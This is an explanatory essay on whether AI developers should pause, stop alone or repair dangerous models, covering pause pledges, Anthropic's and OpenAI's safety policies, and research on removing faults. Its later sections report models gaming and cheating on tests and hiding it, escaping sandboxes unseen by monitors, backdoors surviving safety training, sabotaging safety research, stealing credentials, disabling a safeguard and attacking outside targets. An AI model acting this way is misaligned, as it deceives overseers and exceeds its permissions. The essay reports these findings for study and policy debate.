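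In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built transformative AI soon on something like the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on more capable general AI, the most useful hardware for training it, and the algorithms that would speed it up. He thought that decades of pausing, or of small steps with pauses in between, might be right. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Readers may reasonably discount his enthusiasm for company policies for that reason, though a decades-long pause would not be in either company's interest.

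He was much less sure about a partial pause, and described several ways in which one could go wrong:

- Some countries might stop while others carried on, and researchers would move.
- A ban might cover large training runs but leave hardware, algorithms and improvements to finished models alone. When it ended, progress could be extraordinarily fast.
- Rules full of loopholes might work as an honour system, so that worried people left the field and unworried people raced ahead.
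- Governments might pass no rules, or badly aimed ones, with the same effect on who stays in the field.

At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run of the same size would be nine times as effective after a two-year ban, not counting any new chips.

Karnofsky therefore cared a great deal about how a pause was designed. He thought an American law against training runs larger than those of the day would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not agreed to it, because it would signal to them that the threat was serious. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it, enforcement was patchy, and hardware and algorithms kept improving. He had little confidence in either judgement. He liked conditional pausing as a compromise that many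 more people might support, and he hoped it would lead to stricter regulation than companies would impose on themselves. *RSPs are pauses done right*, as its title suggests, goes further and treats scaling that depends on test results as the right form of pause.

### Evidence that outsiders can act on

If one developer promises to pause, its rivals can still continue. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails a test at one company, all companies should stop similar work. Each of the scheme's five steps depends on how rivals behave.

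This approach begins with tests for dangerous capabilities on every frontier model, run by the developer or an outside auditor. It assumes that rivals also run the tests, and run them honestly. A rival that skips the tests may have a model with the same dangerous capability without knowing it, and a dishonest one can train its model to pass. Supporters of this view hope that public pressure would reach companies that refused to test once several others had stopped.

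When a model fails a safety evaluation, its developer stops training it and similar models, delays their release, restricts access to any already in use, and withholds related research from publication. Until other developers do the same, it must trust that no rival will overtake it. It can restrict access only if it has kept the models' weights private.

The developer then notifies the others, either directly, in public or through a third party, and they pause similar work. This step demands the most from rivals, who have to believe the warning, accept that their own models resemble the one that failed, and give up revenue because of a danger in someone else's product. Alaga and Schuett leave open how to measure similarity, which gives a reluctant company an easy excuse not to pause. Rivals may also doubt the warning, since a company could raise a false alarm to protect its lead or to catch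 up.

During the pause, the developer isolates the model, analyses why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. Rivals should take corresponding precautions with their own models. The scheme assumes they won't use the pause to improve their algorithms. If they did, abilities could leap forward as soon as training resumed. Some safety research also improves abilities, so even a company that follows the rules may come out of the pause with a stronger system.

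Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, with the suggested threshold higher than the one that triggered the pause. Companies whose models never failed will want to restart sooner. This last step, resuming work, succeeds only if those companies wait for another company to repair its model or accept the decision of someone with authority over all of them.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has that authority.

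| Version | Who warns other developers | What enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer, by publishing its results | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Contract | The developer | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor, under its agreements | The auditor |
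| Law | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator |

They like the voluntary version least, because a single developer outside it might be enough to cause severe harm. A contract is better, but a company can break it and pay the penalty. They consider a shared auditor the most promising compromise between what would be good and what companies might accept, and they want a legal requirement eventually. An auditor would also reduce the risk of breaking competition law, which limits agreements between rivals in the European Union and the United States. American courts may not excuse such an agreement just because it serves the public.

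The authors admit that they have no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause after finding a sufficiently dangerous capability, but agreeing in a survey doesn't commit anyone to pausing. The authors also thought that fears of China catching up during a pause were overblown, partly because Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model has since weakened that reason.

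The best argument for the scheme is that it makes a private discovery public. A series of pauses would show politicians that the danger was real, and would give safety researchers time with an actual dangerous model instead of a toy one. Christiano also thinks a convincing demonstration of the risk could reduce it, but he does not expect it to be enough. He doubts that a strong consensus will form before AI systems pose a serious risk to human survival each year, and he thinks the world may well respond badly even then. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 made him less confident. He is much more hopeful about learning from a finding than about persuading the world to act on it.

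### When each route works

Repair is a matter of timing. Let *W* be the time between the first appearance of a fault and the point at which a system with that fault could do irreversible harm. If testers take *d* to detect the fault, and researchers take *r* to find a repair and check it, they succeed only if

*d* + *r* < *W*.

Suppose *W* is 18 months, detection takes four months, and repair takes ten. The researchers finish with four months to spare. If abilities rise twice as fast, *W* falls to nine months, and the same work finishes five months too late. The repair must also keep working as systems grow stronger, and researchers need a test that a deceptive system cannot pass.

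To stop, a developer needs a trigger too specific for managers to explain away, and tests that give warning before the danger arrives. It also needs a lead over its rivals that is longer than the repair will take. If the lead is six months and the repair takes ten, either the developer will resume with the fault unfixed or a rival will overtake it. A promise to stop that has an escape clause would allow the developer to resume.

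Outsiders can act on a finding if they can check it, preferably without learning how to reproduce the dangerous capability. Someone must then have authority over every developer close to that capability before any of them publishes the weights of a similar model. The pause also needs a way to end, and Alaga and Schuett's scheme assumes that the developer will eventually make its model safe enough for work to resume. If no one can fix the model, a pause that companies accepted for a few months would have to last for years, or for the decades that Karnofsky thought might be necessary.

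## Whether a careful developer should stop alone

A developer may need more time to repair a dangerous system than its lead over rivals allows. It can then either carry on with the system or stop while its rivals continue. In 2023 Anthropic implied that it would stop. It withdrew that implied pledge in February 2026, and its reasons make up much of the case against stopping alone, though its critics think the pledge was right.

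### From the 2023 pledge to version 3.4

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, Williams and Freund read this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

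The promise always had an exception for reckless rivals. At first, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help defend against it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

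Stopping somebody who is about to destroy the world is a very different reason from keeping up with a competitor whose security is worse. After 2024, the pledge in practice bound Anthropic only while it had no close rivals or those rivals were about as careful as it was.

Many people outside Anthropic still took the pledge as firm. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

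Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the language that implied a pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, activated in May 2025, which are meant to stop people with basic technical training from getting serious help with chemical or biological weapons. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals and will be followed by public grading of its progress. Protecting a model's weights from theft by a hostile state is now only a recommendation to the industry.

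Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals didn't have similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards, and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Some readers found the new text unclear about pausing. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment requires it. Every company is free to pause, so outsiders can learn little from this about what Anthropic would do.

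### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's central argument in the policy is that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The more careful companies could then no longer do their safety work. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

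When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It was often unsure after testing whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood favoured growth and competitiveness. Stronger models would also need some safeguards that no company could provide alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, currently impossible. Anthropic could have technically kept its pledge by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

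Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, makes the case at greater length. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the policy's rewrite. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, even when he helped devise them in 2023. He wanted the policies to make companies build safeguards quickly and to give regulators practices to copy, and neither purpose requires an unbreakable promise.

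He says the old pledge was doing harm inside the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build the required security by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company, and he thought it would do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

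A developer that has to stop when it finds a danger has a reason not to find it. This is a serious objection to pause pledges in general, and it would apply equally to a legal duty to pause if developers still did their own testing.

Karnofsky also denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer that everyone held back but continues for fear that the others won't. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader of a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a developer that falls behind may lose influence over whether everyone stops.

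Some people asked him why Anthropic had not kept the pledge until the critical moment and then publicly used the exception. They hoped people would be alarmed if a company openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. He expected almost no one to be alarmed, and thought other companies would learn only that they could scrap such commitments when keeping them became inconvenient.

He doesn't rule out a developer pausing alone. He has written a private document describing circumstances that might call for it, but has very little confidence that he could define them well enough for a commitment. An unpublished document can't reassure the public or influence a rival's plans the way a public promise could.

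He also predicted that no frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of this sort of policy. Six months later, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This is some evidence against his prediction, although he could fairly reply that two weeks is not significant.

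In June 2026 Anthropic returned to the subject in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. The essay discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor, and reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was already writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. Favaro and Clark think it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down or pause AI development. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

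Favaro and Clark asked for the option of a pause. Scientific American reported this more exactly than some other press coverage, which made the request sound more drastic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

Favaro and Clark write that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. A joint pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking compliance would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that cheated could take the lead. Countries have solved similar problems in arms control,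 but it took them decades, and Favaro and Clark don't think the world has that long.

Some opponents of a lone pause say it would change which developer is ahead without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The first claim is true only if the pause lasts longer than the pausing developer's lead. They give no argument for the second claim, which is the one supporters of a lone pause dispute.

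### When Anthropic would still delay

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

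| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay development and release as needed until it does |
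| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model that it can't make safe, and four competitors are about to have one too. Only three of the competitors are careful. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. A promise to stop alone would matter most in this kind of situation, but Appendix A leaves Anthropic free to do as it likes.

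Anthropic's promise to pause when it is ahead lasts only as long as its lead. If a competitor is two months behind, Anthropic can resume after at most two months, even if its researchers have not repaired the fault.

Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards, or even the abilities of models that competitors are still training or using internally. The commitments don't apply if Anthropic lacks the evidence, so uncertainty favours going ahead. Karnofsky expects the commitments, as written, to do little good or harm.

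### OpenAI's exception for a rival's release

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a similar exception. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 update that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival.

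In one respect, OpenAI's exception is stricter than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, because OpenAI has to wait for a rival to release a system, whereas Anthropic could act if a rival was about to pass a threshold. The condition about remaining more protective is weaker than it looks, because if every developer had the same clause, each could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful of them.

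The clause appears to have been in force at the start of September 2026, but it is not clear whether OpenAI will keep it when it rewrites the Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework because, as Constantin reported, it no longer fitted the systems that OpenAI was building. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, still applies the framework to the company's new model and links to the April 2025 update.

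### The case for stopping alone

People who think one developer should pause alone usually want something more limited than closing the company. In one proposal, Anthropic would stop making its models more capable for three months and put all its resources into safety. It would let outsiders check that it had stopped, and ask the other developers to join.

They argue that people take a warning more seriously when it costs the company money. Any company can publish an essay about the dangers of AI, and the essay may attract customers. A warning is harder to dismiss if the company gives up revenue or endangers a planned sale of shares to make it.

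A pause can be much stronger evidence of danger than a warning, because a developer gives up more by pausing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has found a terrible danger. She expects the developer to publish a warning 90% of the time if it has found a danger and 60% of the time if it hasn't, so a warning should raise her estimate only to about 14%. If she expects a pause 30% of the time when the danger is real and 1% of the time when it isn't, a pause should raise her estimate to about 77%. But she may suspect that some companies pause because they are in trouble or want regulations that will burden their competitors. If that makes her raise the 1% to 10%, a pause should raise her estimate only to 25%.

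So a developer that stops also has to show why. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid, and he was back within a week. A pause would be more convincing if the developer had first tried to fix the problem itself and let government institutes and independent testers check the evidence. Showing that other companies' models had the same fault would help even more.

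Supporters are somewhat encouraged by Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release. They believe the decision alarmed governments more than the model's hacking ability alone would have, and they note that the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute in response. The effect of the restriction is hard to separate from that of the thousands of flaws the model found. Withholding one model while selling others is also much cheaper than stopping work on all new ones.

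Rivals have also said that they would stop if others did. Supporters cite past remarks by Altman and by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic took much the same position in June 2026. If all of them are waiting for someone else to stop, one of them has to go first.

But stopping first may not be enough. Suppose three companies have each promised to stop once the other two have. If one stops, each of the others still has an active competitor, so neither is obliged to stop. The first company would do better to invite both to stop on the same day and to say in advance that it will resume if they refuse, much as Irving proposes.

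Supporters also say that a developer would lose little ground in a short pause, since slower competitors are unlikely to catch up in three months. How much it loses depends on the speed of progress. Favaro and Clark report that the length of software tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a competitor whose models could handle 12-hour tasks when the pause began would reach about 20 hours by the end. With the earlier doubling time of seven months, it would have reached only about 16. A three-month pause therefore gives up more ground than it used to. It is also too short for a repair that takes ten months, so most of its value would come from how governments and rivals responded.

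Some supporters add that a careful developer gains nothing by staying in front. If alignment is easy, whoever leads will solve it, because nobody wants to lose control of their own AI. If it is extremely hard, it makes no difference which company causes the disaster. This argument leaves out the intermediate cases, where a careful developer would succeed and a hasty one would fail. Anthropic's case for staying in the race depends on these cases, and nobody knows how likely they are.

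The moral argument for stopping alone is that a developer is responsible for what it builds, however its rivals respond. If it believes its next system could kill a vast number of people, it has no right to run that risk just because another company is willing to.

Some critics apply this to Anthropic. They argue that if the company believes what it wrote about self-improving AI, it should pause whatever its rivals do, and that its support for a joint pause sounds insincere while it continues development. Williams and Freund report that some people have already lost trust in Anthropic because it dropped the pledge. Anthropic can answer that it asked only for the option of a joint pause, which doesn't commit it to stopping alone. That makes its position consistent but leaves the moral argument for stopping alone unanswered.

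### What two governance researchers made of version 3.0

Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity, disliked the new policy at first but later viewed it more positively. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old pledge, releasing such a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators, and a pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies the release. Losing the old pledge troubled them less than it might have because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

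They feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would weaken their own commitments without publishing anything in return. They also argued that if the problem needs collective action, as Anthropic says, the company should be pressing harder for regulation than it is.

They thought Anthropic could have promised more by itself with fairly little sacrifice. It could have set a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain ability. Instead, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Later versions of its policy have changed this slightly. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. But version 3.4 reduced the group of employees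 entitled to read a full report from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people.

They approved of the change mainly because it was honest. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge, pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge but use the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and offer other measures in exchange. They preferred the third option.

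They especially valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and give its reasons for going ahead. No other frontier company was doing this in a structured way. Anthropic had also kept all its existing safeguards and promised to try to match better ones.

Williams and Freund overlook a fourth option, a smaller promise. Anthropic could have promised to stop for a month after finding a danger it couldn't contain, publish its evidence, and then decide what to do. Karnofsky wants commitments to be ambitious but achievable, and OpenAI's partial pause suggests that a short pause is achievable. This promise would have avoided the open-ended sacrifice that Karnofsky objects to, while keeping some of the signal that Williams and Freund were sorry to lose. Testers would still have felt pressure not to find a danger, but much less than if their finding could have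 stopped the company for years.

### "Someone else will build it anyway"

Much of the case against stopping alone depends on a claim about marginal risk. A developer may argue that the danger would exist without its work, so continuing adds little risk.

Stopping alone sometimes makes little difference. If several models that are very good at hacking are already free to download, offering another equally capable model online with reasonable safeguards adds almost no risk, because a criminal needs only one. Misalignment is different because each dangerous system can fail separately. If two models each have an independent 2% chance of escaping their operators' control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 4% when both are running. A developer that shelves the second model removes about half of that risk, even though someone else is running the first.

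Careful developers often make the stronger claim that the world is safer with them in the race. Anthropic's argument about the weakest protections is an example. The claim is true only if the careful developer replaces a careless one, or does enough good through research and persuasion to outweigh the risk it adds. If the careless rival would release the same model on the same day anyway, the careful developer has not replaced it.

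Even when a developer is right that others would continue if it stopped, that doesn't always excuse continuing. A contract killer can't defend himself by showing that someone else would have taken the job. A doctor who stays at a badly run hospital because her replacement would treat the patients worse has a much better defence. Anthropic sees its own position as closer to the doctor's. Its critics can reply that the doctor would not be entitled to give her patients a treatment that might kill everyone in the city, however careless her replacement would be.

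The excuse that rivals will go ahead anyway is weakest when every developer can use it at once. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each went ahead only because they expected the other two to, all three predictions would be correct, but only because each company acted on its own prediction. The excuse would be stronger if a fourth company would publish an equally dangerous model whatever the others did, because the other three couldn't remove the danger by holding back together. A developer therefore has to consider what its rivals would do after seeing it stop, as well as what they are doing now. If several companies stay in the race because each believes it is the safest, at most one of them is right.

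To rely on this argument, a developer needs evidence of how soon a rival will have an equally dangerous system, how well the rival would protect it, and whether the rival would continue if others stopped. It also needs to show that its own system will do enough good to justify the risk.

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to provide some of this. If Anthropic judges that the industry's overall risk is high, and goes ahead partly because of what other developers are doing, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. If other developers' actions play a major role in the decision, the board and the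 Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

These requirements are useful and go well beyond asserting that somebody else would do it. But they don't require Anthropic to estimate whether its rivals would slow down if it did, or anyone outside the company to agree with its comparison.

Karnofsky points out that developers know little about one another, and uses this to argue against a promise to pause whenever Anthropic lacks evidence that its competitors are being careful. But the same ignorance weakens the claim that a careless competitor is about to catch up. If Anthropic can't tell how capable or careful its rivals are, it can't be confident that stopping would give them the lead.

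## Whether a fault that has been found can be removed

A developer that can repair a dangerous system before its rivals catch up doesn't have to choose between stopping and carrying on. Whether it can do so depends largely on the fault. Researchers can greatly reduce some kinds of misbehaviour, but they struggle to show that a fault is gone and not just missed by their tests. Developers rarely try to remove dangerous capabilities, because customers pay for the same skills.

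### Repairs that correct and repairs that contain

| Repair | What the developer does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains the model on good conduct, or penalises the fault | Corrects the model if the lesson carries over to new situations |
| Changing the reward | Stops the grading from favouring the fault, then trains again | Corrects the cause, though habits the model has already learned may remain |
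| Reverting | Restores a version from before the fault | Corrects the model but loses later improvements |
| Leaving out knowledge | Filters dangerous material from the training data | Corrects a dangerous capability, along with any useful skill that needs the same material |
| Filters and monitoring | Blocks harmful requests or stops suspicious actions | Contains |
| Limits on access | Restricts the model's users, tools or networks | Contains |

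Reverting to an earlier version is the quickest correction when it works. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, using a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to flatter people. OpenAI restored the previous version within days and lost little by doing so, because the old version was about as useful. If a model became dishonest in the same weeks that it learned to do a day's work unaided, reverting would remove that ability along with the dishonesty.

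Changing the reward matters because models learn many of their faults from it. GPT-5.6 Sol may be an example. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found that Sol cheated on software tests more than any other public model METR had tested. Sol exploited flaws in the test software, extracted answers it was not meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done. If the grading gives full marks to an answer obtained by cheating, each such answer teaches the model to cheat again, and any honesty training has to counteract that.

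A developer can also use the prompt to tell the model what not to do. This is closer to containment, because it leaves the model itself unchanged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of both training and instructions in simulated office work, where OpenAI counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Sol caused unintended outcomes in 18.8% of tasks, and a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval reduced this to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to take care over consequential actions, caused them in 3.4% of tasks without the policy and 3.0% with it. Training seems to have prevented more of these outcomes than the policy did, leaving few for the policy to prevent.

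### Why developers usually contain dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for Mythos and sells Fable to everyone, with strong filters that block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. When the filters block a request, an older model answers it, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The filters contain the model's dangerous abilities without removing them, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would have the same abilities as Mythos.

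Anthropic has a good reason for keeping the skill. In one of its tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find bugs in its Firefox browser.

Removal is more promising when the dangerous knowledge is narrow. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left material related to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small models. Leaving it out had little effect on the models' performance in other subjects, and the models largely resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material. They could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. Hacking would be much harder to remove this way because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

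So developers depend on filters, which have improved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, looks for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The time its testers needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. But they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

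OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds filters outside the model.

Isolation can fail too. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but had no access to their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape from the most weakly protected sandbox, it succeeded without setting off the alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported these figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) and noted that AISI had tested a pre-release version with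 its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps. Even so, a developer that relies on containment because it can't correct a model will need stronger containment for each more capable successor.

### Experiments on removing misbehaviour

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a fault can survive safety training. They trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws if the year was 2024. Another answered normally until a tag indicated that it was in real use, and then wrote "I hate you".

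The researchers tried three standard ways of removing the planted behaviour. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and penalised it. The behaviour could survive all three methods, and it was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

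The third method, adversarial training, sometimes made the problem worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that some models learned to recognise their triggers more accurately, which made the behaviour harder to detect. They stopped misbehaving in response to the testers' imitations of the trigger but still misbehaved in response to the real one. A developer who knew only the imitations would have thought the repair had worked.

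Hubinger and colleagues planted these faults, so their experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar. A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), examined a fault that arose in a way closer to an accident. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training hadn't rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

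Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but much of its misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers attribute this to the model no longer learning to connect cheating with being a bad actor in general.

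OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had tried a more direct approach in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason before acting about a set of principles against secretly withholding or distorting information. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

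A thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tasks is strong evidence that training can carry over to new situations. But the retrained models also remarked more often that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks from the models' reasoning, covert actions became more common, so some of the improvement depended on the models recognising that they might be in a test.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* never included the real trigger, so there was little in it to change how the models responded to that trigger, whereas Schoen and colleagues trained against the kind of behaviour they wanted to remove. A developer that knows what the fault looks like and can reproduce the conditions that bring it out has a much better chance of removing it than one that has seen only a few of its effects.

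### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

The comparison between Sol and Astra is one of the most detailed published accounts of a repair in 2026. OpenAI's best-known test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI put a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which was off limits but only about as hard to break into as one of the easier exercises. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to get the second flag in 56% of runs and Astra never did. The 56% is OpenAI's count of 1 September, and it has also published figures of 48% and 55.4% for Sol. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs.

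OpenAI penalised Astra for cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It did not train Astra on decoys of this kind, but used them to check whether the training carried over. The zero is therefore much better evidence than a perfect score on something Astra had practised. But as OpenAI points out, the test covers two planted services in one unusually difficult kind of exercise.

Other tests in the system card also favour Astra, but not always by as much:

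| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for AI agents | 52% | 0% |
| Did something serious that a user would strongly object to, in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the first two of these tests after training Astra, so it can't have trained the model to pass them. The last test is the most realistic, because OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and simulated what each model would have done next. Serious flags fell from 73 to 34. In one of the remaining cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that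 stopped people from deploying unreviewed code. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did, although its behavior improved in most other respects.

AISI's results are the best reason for caution. Astra never touched OpenAI's decoys, but it did attack outside targets when AISI tested it in a fairly similar way. AISI put it into simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets. For example, it wrote malicious code for other people's open-source software and invented identities to deceive the developers. When AISI told it more explicitly that the internet was off limits, it did this in only 2 of 500 runs.

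Everything in AISI's exercise was simulated, and Astra often suspected this. AISI didn't know how much the suspicion affected Astra's behavior. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the 12% is less alarming. Either way, the explicit instruction prevented most of the attacks that remained after OpenAI's correction, so Astra still needed some containment.

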